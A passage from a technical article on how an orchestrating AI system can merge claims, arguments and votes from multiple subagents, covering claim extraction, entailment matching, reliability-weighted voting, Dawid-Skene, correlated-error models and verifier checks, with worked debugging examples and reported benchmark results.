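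That last reason is weaker than the others because evidence can conflict too. Two test runs may give opposite results, and the orchestrator then needs a rule for merging them. Williamson proposed in 2009 that belief merging could do this, but later concluded that three of six standard axioms needed changing. One of them, the counterpart of IC2, requires a group to combine all its members' evidence whenever that evidence is consistent. Williamson objects that this can reward the least careful member. Suppose almost everyone uses a 99 per cent confidence level and estimates a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, while one person settles for 95 per cent and reports 0.36 to 0.44. The two ranges are consistent, so the group must adopt the narrower one, although the others would not accept a 95 per cent confidence level.

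The orchestrator also has to decide what counts as evidence. Williamson defines it as whatever a source can rationally take for granted in the inquiry. The most cautious proposed rule keeps only what every source takes for granted. In the earlier debugging example, this would lose the conclusion that the parser is at fault, since the three reports share no single claim about the fault. A more permissive rule keeps any uncontentious claim that at least one source takes for granted, and it recovers the conclusion if nobody disputes the reports.

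The orchestrator can use the permissive rule only if it knows which claims are contentious, and it can't tell that from a subagent's silence. A subagent that doesn't mention a claim may never have looked at it, or may have examined it and found the evidence too weak. To find out which, the orchestrator would have to ask for the test output, the passages read and any inconclusive checks, which would take up the context that delegation was meant to save.

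## How can reports written in ordinary language be merged claim by claim?

The merging rules described so far start from a table of answers, but most subagents return prose, so the orchestrator has to build the table itself. It extracts the claims from each report, matches those that mean the same thing, records which sources accept or deny each one, and states the constraints between claims. It can then merge the answers and write up the result. Language models usually do much of this work, so each step can introduce errors that no subagent made.

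### Extracting the claims

*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system that merges related news articles claim by claim. A language model splits each article into short claims that make sense on their own, so "it failed again" might become "the login test failed on the second run". For each claim, the model copies the words it relied on. An ordinary program then searches the article for the quotation and drops the claim if it finds no close match.

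This check proves that the quoted words exist, but not that they support the claim. The model may have misread the passage or filled in the wrong name or date. For example, it could turn "we cleared the cache and it still failed" into "the cache failed", when the subagent meant that the test failed.

Extraction can also obscure who made a claim. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), which follows the claims in a news story through the outputs of interacting agents, treats "Officials said P" as support for the claim that officials said P, not for P itself. Similarly, if a subagent writes that the programmer considers a patch safe, the orchestrator shouldn't count this as the subagent's own judgment that the patch is safe.

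A model that checks the same claims twice can reach different verdicts. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a model split research answers into claims and judged whether the cited passages supported them. Rerunning the same requests changed 10 to 14 per cent of the verdicts, though the overall rates moved by at most four percentage points. Stable overall rates don't help an orchestrator that acts on a single claim, because the verdict on that claim may still change.

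### Matching claims that mean the same

Programs often match claims by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. But claims about the same subject can have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other. Guan's example is "30 killed" and "47 killed". If the orchestrator treated these as the same claim, it would record two sources in agreement and hide the conflict.

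Guan therefore adds an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The system merges two claims only if each follows from the other. Without this check, the precision of the matching fell from 90 to 71 per cent. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same test to decide whether an agent has preserved a claim it received. Claims A and B count as equivalent if

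p(A entails B) ≥ t and p(B entails A) ≥ t,

where p is the probability that the entailment model assigns and t is a chosen threshold.

A wrong match can also create a conflict. Suppose three reviewers report on a patch:

- Reviewer 1: "The patch breaks nothing in the payment module."
- Reviewer 2: "The patch breaks nothing."
- Reviewer 3: "The patch breaks the CSV export."

If the orchestrator treats the first two statements as the same claim, it finds a two-to-one majority that the patch breaks nothing, and a conflict between Reviewers 1 and 3. But Reviewer 1 spoke only about payments, so the vote on the whole patch is one to one, and Reviewer 1 may agree with Reviewer 3 about the export. The two-way test prevents this mistake because Reviewer 2's statement implies Reviewer 1's but not the reverse.

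Checking every pair of claims for contradictions soon takes a lot of computation, since 200 claims form 19,900 pairs. Guan's system checks only unmerged pairs that have similar embeddings or share a name or number, so it can miss a contradiction between differently worded claims. Even checking every pair would miss three-way conflicts, such as the earlier one over library and Python versions.

### Recording positions and constraints

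The orchestrator also needs each source's position on each claim. *Beyond Final Outcomes* uses a score from 0 (rejection) to 1 (strong support), with 0.5 for a neutral or uncertain stance. If the orchestrator measures distance by the difference between scores, a 0.5 adds the same distance whether the merged answer is yes or no. A source that scores 0.5 therefore affects the result no more than one that doesn't mention the claim, but the orchestrator should still record the two cases separately.

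When two claims contradict each other, the constraint is simply that they can't both be true. The project's rule for merging patches links three claims rather than two, so the orchestrator has to get it from the user or the project's documents. Without this rule, even distance-based merging reproduces the contradiction in the patch example.

### Writing up the result

Merging can introduce errors even when the sources agree. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) lists several, such as extending a finding about early-stage patients to all patients or adding doubt to a well-supported fact.

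Guan's system requires the writing model to end each sentence with identifiers for the claims it used. A program links these identifiers to the quoted passages, and another model checks whether the passages support every fact in the sentence. The links stay intact even if the models perform badly, but a linked passage may still not support the sentence. For statements backed by several articles, the system raised the recall of supporting passages from 38 to 64 per cent. It also let people check each claim 3.4 times faster.

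A claim can lose its provenance when another agent reuses it. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation* tests whether each agent's output still contains the claim and correctly repeats its support status, source, evidence and history of transmission. A false claim can pass this test. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, describes reliable claim-level provenance over long runs as an open problem, because agents summarise evidence, store it in memory and reuse it in new forms.

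### Merging opinions before summarising them

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested whether merging opinions before writing gives better summaries than leaving the merging to a language model. They used short Rotten Tomatoes reviews of 914 films, with an average of 94 per film. The model Qwen2.5-72B extracted each critic's opinions on plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.

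Each critic's belief set contains a score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) for every aspect the critic mentioned. A possible merged result assigns 0 or 1 to each of the seven aspects, so there are 128 possible results. The distance between a result w and a critic's scores s is

Σ |w_j − s_j|, summed over the aspects j that the critic mentioned.

If all the scores are 0 or 1, this is the Hamming distance. The program selects the result with the smallest total distance, as under the sum rule. If several results tie, it averages them, so an aspect with evenly split scores gets 0.5.

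The method allows constraints, but the study didn't use any, so with yes-or-no opinions the merging amounts to a majority vote on each claim. The experiment therefore tests whether merging before writing helps, but not whether distance-based merging can resolve contradictions between linked claims.

After merging, a language model wrote a statement about each aspect and then combined the statements into a summary. Aghaebe and colleagues compared this with Fusion-of-N, which gave the model all the reviews at once to synthesise. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries out of 10 on five criteria: covering the opinions, preserving whether each was positive or negative, showing disagreement, reflecting how common each view was, and staying grounded in the reviews. The table shows the scores for two of these criteria.

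| Summarising model | Disagreement: all reviews at once | Disagreement: merged first | Grounding: all reviews at once | Grounding: merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 8.11 | 8.52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 8.73 | 8.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 8.19 | 8.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 4.96 | 8.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 2.16 | 7.94 |

A second baseline had four of the models answer questions about the reviews before summarising them. It scored only 1.95 to 2.78 for showing disagreement. Using Fusion-of-N to write up the merged opinions did not consistently improve the results. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the site's own summaries, stayed between 0.80 and 0.87 for every method.

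Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that merging first makes the quality of a summary depend less on the model. The two Llama models improved greatly, but part of their original problem may have been that they weren't doing the task at all. For the one film whose summaries the paper prints, both responded to the full set of reviews with programming instructions instead of a summary. The other three models gained little, and GPT-5 became worse at showing disagreement.

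One likely reason is that the merged scores don't include the size of the majority. If 50 critics like a plot and 44 dislike it, the writing model receives the same 1 as if all 94 liked it. The model can still contrast strong performances with a weak script, and the judge may have rewarded this even though the criterion concerned disagreement between critics. The researchers also read summaries for 50 films and found that merging kept more minority views, but they had chosen films on which the scores clearly differed. An orchestrator using this method would need to keep the vote counts and source names alongside the merged answers, since the writing model receives neither.

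### Merging graphs of arguments

Agents can also return the arguments behind their verdicts. In Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, each agent builds a tree of arguments for and against a claim about a future event. Every argument supports or attacks the claim or another argument, and has a base score between 0 and 1. A program then merges the trees. It combines two arguments if their embeddings are similar enough and both support, or both attack, the same argument in the merged tree. The combined argument's base score is the average or the maximum of the two original scores.

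To judge the claim, the program combines supporting arguments of strengths v₁, v₂ and so on into

S = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…,

and the attacking arguments into A in the same way. If the claim has base score b, its final strength is b + (1 − b)(S − A) when support is stronger and b − b(A − S) when attack is stronger.

We can apply a simplified version of their example to the claim that a patch is safe, with a base score of 0.5. One agent gives a supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an attacking argument of strength 0.2, so its tree gives the claim a strength of 0.80. The other agent's supporting argument has a strength of 0.4 and its attacking argument 0.7, which gives 0.35. If the two attacking arguments make the same point, the program averages their strengths to 0.45. The two supporting arguments make different points, so the program combines their strengths to 0.88. The claim's merged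 strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.45) ≈ 0.72. If the program fails to match the attacking arguments, it counts the same objection twice and the merged strength falls to 0.56.

Gorur and colleagues tested the method on 2,923 questions from one forecasting site and 388 from another. They used six older models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended before the events. Some agents also received news abstracts. On the larger dataset, one pair of agents answered 75 and 57 per cent of questions correctly on their own, and 76 per cent after merging. Another pair, with deeper trees, fell from 63 and 56 per cent to 43 per cent. Averaging usually worked better than taking the maximum. Combinations of three agents often did better than two of their members, but not always better than the best one.

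The merged graph keeps every argument on its original side, so a minority objection still counts. It can also keep track of where each argument came from, since each combined argument is a set of the agents' original arguments. But averaging ignores how many agents made the same point, so ten matching arguments of strength 0.7 count the same as one. This is useful if the agents copied one another, but it discards independent confirmation.

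The method also assumes that agents always agree on whether one argument supports or attacks another. If one agent treats a patch's small size as a reason to merge it and another treats it as a reason not to, the program keeps two separate arguments and doesn't mark the disagreement.

### Merging reasoning steps

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, do count repetition. Four open models each answer a question three times. Another model turns each answer into a graph that links every step to its premises, and the program merges equivalent steps using embeddings and a check by a language model. A fact's weight is the share of answers that state it. A later step c has the weight

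W(c) = α(c) × max φ(h),

where α(c) is the share of answers that support the step, and φ(h) is the average weight of the premises in a set h that leads to it. The answer with the greatest weight wins.

Suppose seven of twelve answers favour merging a patch and five oppose it. The delegation method of Sakai and colleagues multiplies each side's share of the answers by the average weight of its strongest premise set. If that weight is 0.3 for merging and 0.5 against, the totals are 7/12 × 0.3 = 0.175 and 5/12 × 0.5 = 0.208. The minority wins because its members share more of their reasoning.

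Across 1,619 questions on law, science, medicine, stories and logic, the graph method was right 69.4 per cent of the time and a majority vote 69.0 per cent. The gain was larger when the vote was tied, with the graph method right 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.9 per cent for a random choice. On law, science and medicine, there were 58 questions that the graph method got right and the vote got wrong, and 33 where the reverse was true. The graph method did no better than voting on the stories, where correct answers often relied on different reasoning and so shared fewer steps.

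The results depended on careful extraction and matching. In a single run, using a smaller model for extraction lowered accuracy from 69.9 to 68.3 per cent, just below majority voting. Skipping the language model's check of the matches lowered it to 67.5 per cent. Human raters agreed with 83 per cent of the merged pairs and 98 per cent of the pairs kept separate, so most mistakes were incorrect merges rather than missed matches. The raters judged 64 per cent of the extracted steps fully grounded in the original reasoning, 32 per cent partly grounded and 3 per cent unsupported.

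The graph keeps minority answers and their reasoning, and records which answers support each step. In one tax question, eight of the twelve answers misidentified the taxpayer, and the graph showed where the four correct ones diverged. In 80 per cent of the cases where both the graph method and the vote were wrong, at least one of the twelve answers was right. In a study, 18 volunteers took a median of 3.4 minutes per question to find the main reason for an answer and the point of disagreement using the graph, compared with 5.1 minutes using the vote count and the full answers, and were equally accurate with both. But the weights measure repetition rather than truth, so a mistake that several models share also gains weight.

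### Asking one model to synthesise the reports

The simplest alternative is to give all the reports to one language model and ask for a combined answer. Mixture-of-Agents, a method from 2024, repeats this in layers. Several models answer a question, and each model in the next layer reads all their answers and writes a new one. Parulekar and colleagues tested a version in which the models are warned that some of the answers may be wrong and told not to simply copy them.

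With the same four models, it answered 70.3 per cent of questions correctly, slightly more than Reasoning Consensus, and used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process). It did better on graduate-level science (63.1 per cent against 58.4) but worse on stories about where objects had been placed (47.1 per cent against 52.3). A model that reads whole answers can find a flaw in an argument that a count of matching steps would miss, but it can also adopt a mistake from the answers it reads.

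Free-form synthesis often loses claims that only one source makes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer 100 research questions. Grok 4.6 then combined their answers in two ways. In direct synthesis, it read the three answers and wrote the final one. In the two-stage version, it wrote notes on the claims, conflicts, calculations and named sources, then used only the question and those notes to write the answer in a separate call. A separate judge checked the results against a list of what a good answer should contain.

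| How many of the three answers met a requirement | Share still met after direct synthesis | Share still met after two-stage synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Two | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| One | 43.7% | 51.1% |

Direct synthesis therefore lost more than half of the useful points that only one model had provided. It scored 69.1 overall, compared with 70.5 for Claude Opus 5 alone and 71.0 for the two-stage version. The two-stage version also produced three times as much text, so its higher score doesn't establish that taking notes helps. On the 68 questions where both methods reported the same version of Grok, direct synthesis scored 1.7 points higher.

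The notes do record what happened to a claim. For a question about New Zealand's steel market, they included an instruction to present one model's employment figures as an estimate rather than official data, and the final answer kept that warning. For a question about insurance for journalists, they recorded a decision to leave out a ranking of insurers because nobody had compared the policies' wording. Direct synthesis leaves no such record, so an orchestrator would have to compare the final answer with all the original reports to find that a claim was missing, and the comparison wouldn't show why.

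## How much weight should each report get?

A plain vote counts every report equally, even if one subagent is right nine times out of ten and another is barely better than guessing. Giving the better source more weight should help, but the orchestrator often has no record of which sources were right in the past to use in setting the weights.

### The best weights for independent sources

Suppose three subagents judge whether a patch breaks anything else. The first is right 90% of the time and reports that the patch is harmless. The other two are each right 70% of the time and report that it is harmful. Their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand.

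A report's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a source that is right with probability *a* whichever answer is true, the ratio is a/(1 − a). The first report favours the patch by 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1, and each of the other two counts against it by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 to 1. Ratios from independent reports multiply, so together those two count against it by 5.44 to 1. The odds that the patch is harmless are 9/5.44 ≈ 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62 per cent. The good source outweighs the two weaker ones, but a third weak source against the patch would raise their combined ratio to 12.7 and reverse the decision.

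Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the calculation becomes a vote in which each source has the weight

log(a/(1 − a)).

With natural logarithms, the weights here are 2.20 for the first source and 0.85 for each of the others. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and a report from a source that is usually wrong counts toward the opposite answer. If the two answers weren't equally likely beforehand, the orchestrator also adds the logarithm of their prior odds.

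Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, are usually credited with showing that no other rule is right more often under these assumptions. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof. For any split of the votes, either one side is right and the other wrong, or the reverse. The weighted vote always picks the more probable of these two cases, so no rule can improve on it. They also prove that its probability of error is at most exp(−Φ/2), where

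Φ = Σ (aᵢ − ½) · log(aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ)), summed over the sources.

A 90 per cent source adds 0.88 to Φ, but a 60 per cent source adds only 0.04.

Weak sources can still help. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider two voters who are right 90 per cent of the time and three who are right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority is right with probability 0.877, worse than following one of the best voters. The weighted vote reaches 0.927, because the two best voters decide whenever they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

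A source's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on how accurate the other sources are. If three sources have accuracies of 55, 60 and 70 per cent, the most accurate one outweighs the other two combined and decides every question. If the weakest improves to 65 per cent, any two sources outweigh the third, so the best rule is a simple majority.

Many tools make one kind of mistake more often than the other, so their two possible answers need different weights. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the general formula. If a source returns "yes" for a true claim with probability α and "no" for a false one with probability β, its "yes" adds log(α/(1 − β)) to the log-odds that the claim is true, and its "no" adds log((1 − α)/β). For example, if a test suite passes 98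 per cent of harmless patches but also 60 per cent of harmful ones, a pass favours the patch by only 0.98/0.60 ≈ 1.6 to 1, while a failure counts against it by 0.40/0.02 = 20 to 1.

The best weight also depends on the number of possible answers. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove that with K options it is log((K − 1)a/(1 − a)), and they call the resulting rule Optimal Weight. With four options, the ratio for a 90 per cent source is 27, while two 70 per cent sources that agree have a combined ratio of 7 × 7 = 49. The weaker pair now outweighs the stronger source, because independent sources with three wrong options to choose from rarely make the same mistake. But Kim and colleagues found that when language models are wrong, they often choose the same wrong option, so the rule can give their agreement too much weight.

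### Estimating accuracy with and without an answer key

If the orchestrator has checked some of a source's earlier answers, it can use the share that were right as an estimate of the source's accuracy. This works badly for short records, because a source that got five out of five would have an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent and an infinite weight. For k right answers out of m, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the simpler weight k/m − ½, which stays finite but can't take full advantage of a single excellent source. A Bayesian orchestrator that starts with no view about a source's accuracy would use log((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)). A source that got five out of five would then get the same weight as one known to be right 86 per cent of the time.

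Often there are no checked answers at all. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in patient records, where observers make errors and the true value may be unavailable. With the right answers, we could calculate each source's accuracy, and with the accuracies, we could calculate the most probable answers. Their method starts from a guess and improves the two in turn. A simplified version of one round has four steps:

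1. Take the majority answer on each claim as provisionally correct, which *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes as a common starting point.
2. Estimate each source's accuracy from how often it agrees with these answers.
3. Vote again with log-odds weights, and calculate how probable each answer is.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, using these probabilities instead of definite answers.

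Suppose five subagents, A to E, judge ten claims. A and B agree with the majority on the first nine claims but lose the vote on the tenth by three to two. C, D and E each agree with the majority on six claims, including the tenth.

| Subagents | Agreement with the majority | Weight | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 of 10 claims | 2.20 each | 99% |
| C, D and E | 6 of 10 claims | 0.41 each | 50% |

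On the tenth claim, A and B now have a total weight of 4.39 against 1.22, so their answer has an estimated 96 per cent probability of being correct. This raises their estimated accuracy further and leaves C, D and E with almost no weight in the next round. The full method repeats these steps until the estimates settle, and estimates separate error rates for each possible true answer.

The result is sensible if A and B are independent experts. But A and B agree on all ten claims, so they could be two copies of one model. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are accurate, and on the tenth claim a single source would have overruled three others.

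*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) found the same failure in real models. Thirteen agents built on five base models answered 160 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Six agents used Llama 3.2 and were right 43 to 49 per cent of the time, while four used Qwen 2.5 and were right 76 to 83 per cent. A majority vote was right on 62.4 per cent of the questions and Dawid–Skene on 50.0 per cent. Dawid–Skene ranked the Llama agents as the most reliable, and its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8 per cent of the questions.

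On simulated agents with independent errors, the same program beat majority voting by 99.2 to 97.8 per cent, so the dependence between errors caused the failure. Dawid–Skene also beat majority voting on all three tasks in *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024), which used eight to ten small models as judges. According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013), Dawid–Skene can find the right answers even when most sources are spammers, but majority voting is less affected when Dawid–Skene's assumptions are false.

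### Using what one answer predicts about another

Second-order methods use information about how sources expect one another to answer. Prelec and colleagues introduced the best-known one, the "surprisingly popular" rule, in 2017. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more common than predicted.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of reviewers think a function is safe and expect 80 per cent of the panel to agree. The other 40 per cent know about a hidden fault, but expect 70 per cent of the panel to miss it. On average, the reviewers predict that 24 per cent of the panel will answer "unsafe". "Unsafe" wins despite being the minority answer, because it gets 40 per cent of the votes, more than predicted.

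Ai and colleagues calculate predictions from the models' answers to many questions instead of asking the models for them. They measure how often model *i* gives one answer when model *j* gives another, which doesn't require an answer key. Their theory assumes that every question has the same number of options, that the order of the options doesn't affect the models, and that each model does at least as well as guessing. The main results also assume that the models' errors are independent, although an appendix extends them to a more general setting.

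Under these assumptions, the surprisingly popular rule tends to do worse than a majority vote. Suppose two models are always right and two guess between two options. If both guessers choose the wrong one, the vote is tied at two to two. The first two models always agree, so each one's answer makes the other's predictable. This gives the right answer an expected 2.33 votes, more than the two it received, so the surprisingly popular rule rejects it.

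Inverse Surprising Popularity reverses the prediction. For each model, it calculates how the others would be expected to vote if that model had given a different answer. In the same example, the right answer is then expected to get only 1.67 votes but gets two, so it wins. The method favours models that tend to agree with each other, which makes sense if they agree because they are accurate. But two copies of a poor model also agree all the time, so the method would favour them too.

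Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer's average lead is at least as large under their rule as under majority voting, though a larger average lead doesn't guarantee more correct decisions. They also use the agreement rates to estimate each model's accuracy, and put the estimates into Optimal Weight. With the strongest models from four families, using this method instead of majority voting raised accuracy from 72.2 to 73.7 per cent on pairs of responses that people had compared, from 89.3 to 90.4 on MMLU, and from 85.2 to 85.8 on predicting which women would leave a maternal health programme. The best single model did slightly better than either method on MMLU, at 91.0 per cent.

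### Modelling shared errors

Balasubramanian and colleagues borrow the Ising model from physics, which describes how neighbouring particles influence one another. Each judge gets its own term, and so does each pair of judges. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j says "yes" and 0 otherwise, the log-odds that the answer is "yes" are

b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ,

where the second sum covers all pairs. The term bⱼₖ measures how much more strongly judges j and k tend to say "yes" together when that answer is right than when it is wrong. If there is no difference, the pair terms disappear, and the rule becomes a weighted vote whose weights allow for the dependence.

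In one example, two of three judges say "yes". A method that uses each judge's error rates but assumes the judges are independent gives "yes" a probability of 97 per cent. The correct probability is 4 per cent, because this combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the answer is "no". The judges are unusual, since two of them mostly say "yes" when the answer is "no", so the example doesn't show how large the error usually is.

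They also tested the method on six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, without giving it any right answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The method needs many past answers from the same judges, and these results are based on 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. Larger panels need more data because they contain more pairs of judges. Six judges form 15 pairs, and twenty form 190. An orchestrator that sets up a new panel for one task can't estimate these terms.

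*CARE* (Zhao, Shin et al., 2026) looks for hidden causes that affect many judges at once. Judges' scores depend on a text's quality, but may also depend on its length or style. CARE measures how the scores vary together, separates direct links between judges from influences they all share, and treats the strongest shared influence as quality. This goes wrong if a bias affects the scores more than quality does, for example if every judge mainly rewards length. The researchers suggest using a small set of human ratings as a safeguard.

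They tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small and medium-sized models as judges. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, on average 12.75 per cent below majority voting. The largest reduction, 26.8 per cent, was on a dataset where averaging the scores would have achieved most of it. For yes-or-no judgments and preferences, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate on five of six datasets. The choice of version mattered, however. On one preference dataset, the better version was right 69.5 per cent of the time, a majority vote 62.6 per cent and the other version 54.3 per cent.

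Berti-Equille uses a simpler correction called BP-TD, which gives each of k similar agents a weight of about 1/k, so the group counts as roughly one vote. It groups agents by base model, or by how often they give the same answer. It then estimates reliability in rounds, much as Dawid–Skene does. On the 160 MMLU questions, grouping by base model raised accuracy from 62.4 to 71.6 per cent. On 10,000 questions, the gain was smaller, from 67.4 to 70.7 per cent. Almost all of that gain came from the initial weights, and the later rounds mainly helped rank the agents.

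On the smaller set, BP-TD also did better than CARE (58.0 per cent) and Inverse Surprising Popularity (63.9 per cent), though Berti-Equille had to modify CARE slightly and reimplement the other method from its published equations. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CARE scored 68.3 per cent, majority voting 65.0 and BP-TD 58.6. Neither CARE nor BP-TD differed from majority voting by a statistically significant amount.

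Discounting similar agents helps only if they are worse than the rest. Berti-Equille formed hundreds of smaller panels from the same agents. On MMLU, BP-TD beat majority voting in 98 per cent of the random panels whose largest group was not the most accurate, but lost in 84 per cent of those whose largest group was the most accurate. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent raised the accuracy of majority voting from 61 to 81 per cent, while BP-TD stayed at 71 to 72 per cent because it discounted the copies.

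Shapley and Grofman suggest a better method when such groups' accuracy is known. Each group first settles on one answer, then casts a vote with a weight based on its accuracy. In Berti-Equille's panel, a Qwen group that is right about 76 per cent of the time would get more than twice the weight of a Llama group that is right 47 per cent of the time. BP-TD initially gives the two groups equal weight.

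Without an answer key, the orchestrator can't easily tell whether its largest group is strong or weak. Berti-Equille tried two statistics for this, and neither was reliable. But choosing the agent that did best on 20 labelled questions gave 80.5 per cent accuracy on MMLU, compared with 71.1 per cent for BP-TD. An orchestrator that can check 20 earlier answers should therefore do so before using a complicated weighting method.

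### Using a source's stated confidence

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish easy claims from hard ones. A subagent could instead state how confident it is in each claim. If it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the claims it makes with 90 per cent confidence are true, the orchestrator can use log(c/(1 − c)) as the weight for a claim with confidence c.

Overconfidence makes this formula risky, because the weight rises steeply near certainty. Suppose a subagent says it is 99 per cent sure, but is right only 80 per cent of the time when it says so. The formula gives its report a weight of 4.60, enough to outvote five independent sources that are each right 70 per cent of the time. The proper weight is 1.39, which two of those sources would outvote. The orchestrator should therefore base the weight on how often claims marked "99 per cent sure" have been right.

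Sun and colleagues encountered this problem with confidence scores taken from the probabilities that models assign to "Yes" and "No", rather than from confidence stated in words. Some models gave extreme scores even when their judgments were poor. The researchers' method, SkillAggregation, estimates how closely each model's answers match the truth. Extreme scores inflate this estimate, so the most overconfident models could gain the most influence. To counter this, the researchers added a penalty that shrinks large estimates. The complete method was the most accurate on most of their tasks, but it also uses the text of each question, so that result doesn't measure the benefit of the penalty alone.

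### When reliability is unknown

An orchestrator with no information about its sources might give them equal weights. Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, argues that this is reasonable when merging preferences, where each group member can claim an equal say, but not when merging beliefs. Equal weights then assume that the sources are equally reliable, which is substantial information the orchestrator doesn't have.

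In a debugging version of one of Liberatore's examples, two subagents rate three explanations of a crash from 0 (most plausible) to 3 (least plausible), and the orchestrator chooses the explanation with the lowest weighted total.

| Explanation | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Equal weights | Subagent 1 doubled | Subagent 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cache | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
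| Network | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With equal weights, the orchestrator concludes that the cache is at fault. If it then learns that the first subagent is twice as reliable, the cache and the network tie. The orchestrator would therefore reach a definite conclusion while knowing nothing about reliability, then lose that conclusion after learning more.

Liberatore proposes considering every possible set of positive weights and accepting only what holds under all of them. Here, no explanation can be ruled out, because the network is the best explanation if the first subagent's report gets three times the weight of the second's, and the parser is the best if the weights are reversed. With the drastic distance, this approach gives the same result as pooling the reports. Pooling ignores how many sources support a claim, which is a weakness if the sources are equally reliable but appropriate if their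 reliability is unknown.

The drawback is that one dissenting source can block a conclusion that a hundred others support, because some set of weights lets it outweigh them all. Liberatore also allows a limit on the weights when no source is much more reliable than the others. An orchestrator can often set such a limit from a rough idea of how reliable its sources are. Suppose it believes that three independent sources are each right between 70 and 80 per cent of the time, and they split two to one. Even if the two in the majority are right only 70 per cent of the time, their total weight of 1.69 exceeds the dissenter's maximum of 1.39, so the majority answer holds under every permitted weighting. If the range is 65 to 85 per cent, the majority's total could be as low as 1.24 and the dissenter's weight as high as 1.73, so the orchestrator should leave the claim open until it has checked the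 sources or the claim itself.

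## When should a verifier or a tool overrule the vote?

Voting and weighting use only what the sources have reported. The orchestrator can also check a disputed claim by running a test, looking up a record or asking a verifier to judge it. If the check contradicts the vote, the orchestrator needs an estimate of how often the check accepts false claims and how often it rejects true ones.

Suppose three independent sources, each right 70 per cent of the time, report that a patch is correct, and that correct and faulty patches were equally likely beforehand. Their reports favour the patch by (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. A verifier that rejects 10 per cent of correct patches and 80 per cent of faulty ones then rejects this one. Its rejection counts 8 to 1 against the patch, so the odds fall to 12.7/8 ≈ 1.59 to 1, and the patch is still 61 per cent likely to be correct.

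If all three sources copied one report, they count as one vote. The odds that the patch is correct are then 2.33/8 ≈ 0.29 to 1, a probability of about 23 per cent. The verifier should therefore overrule three copied votes but not three independent ones.

If the verifier rejected 30 per cent of correct patches instead of 10, it would be only 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong patch as a correct one. The rejected patch would still be 83 per cent likely to be correct if the sources were independent. These figures all assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the sources' mistakes, which is doubtful if the verifier runs on the same model as the sources.

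| Check | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms used | This proof doesn't work, though the statement may be true |
| Test suite | The program behaved as expected in the tested cases | The program is wrong, or the test demands something the task didn't |
| Database lookup | The record held this value when the tool read it | The record is different, missing, out of date or about something else |
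| Model judge | A model found the answer convincing | A model found the answer unconvincing |

### Proof checkers

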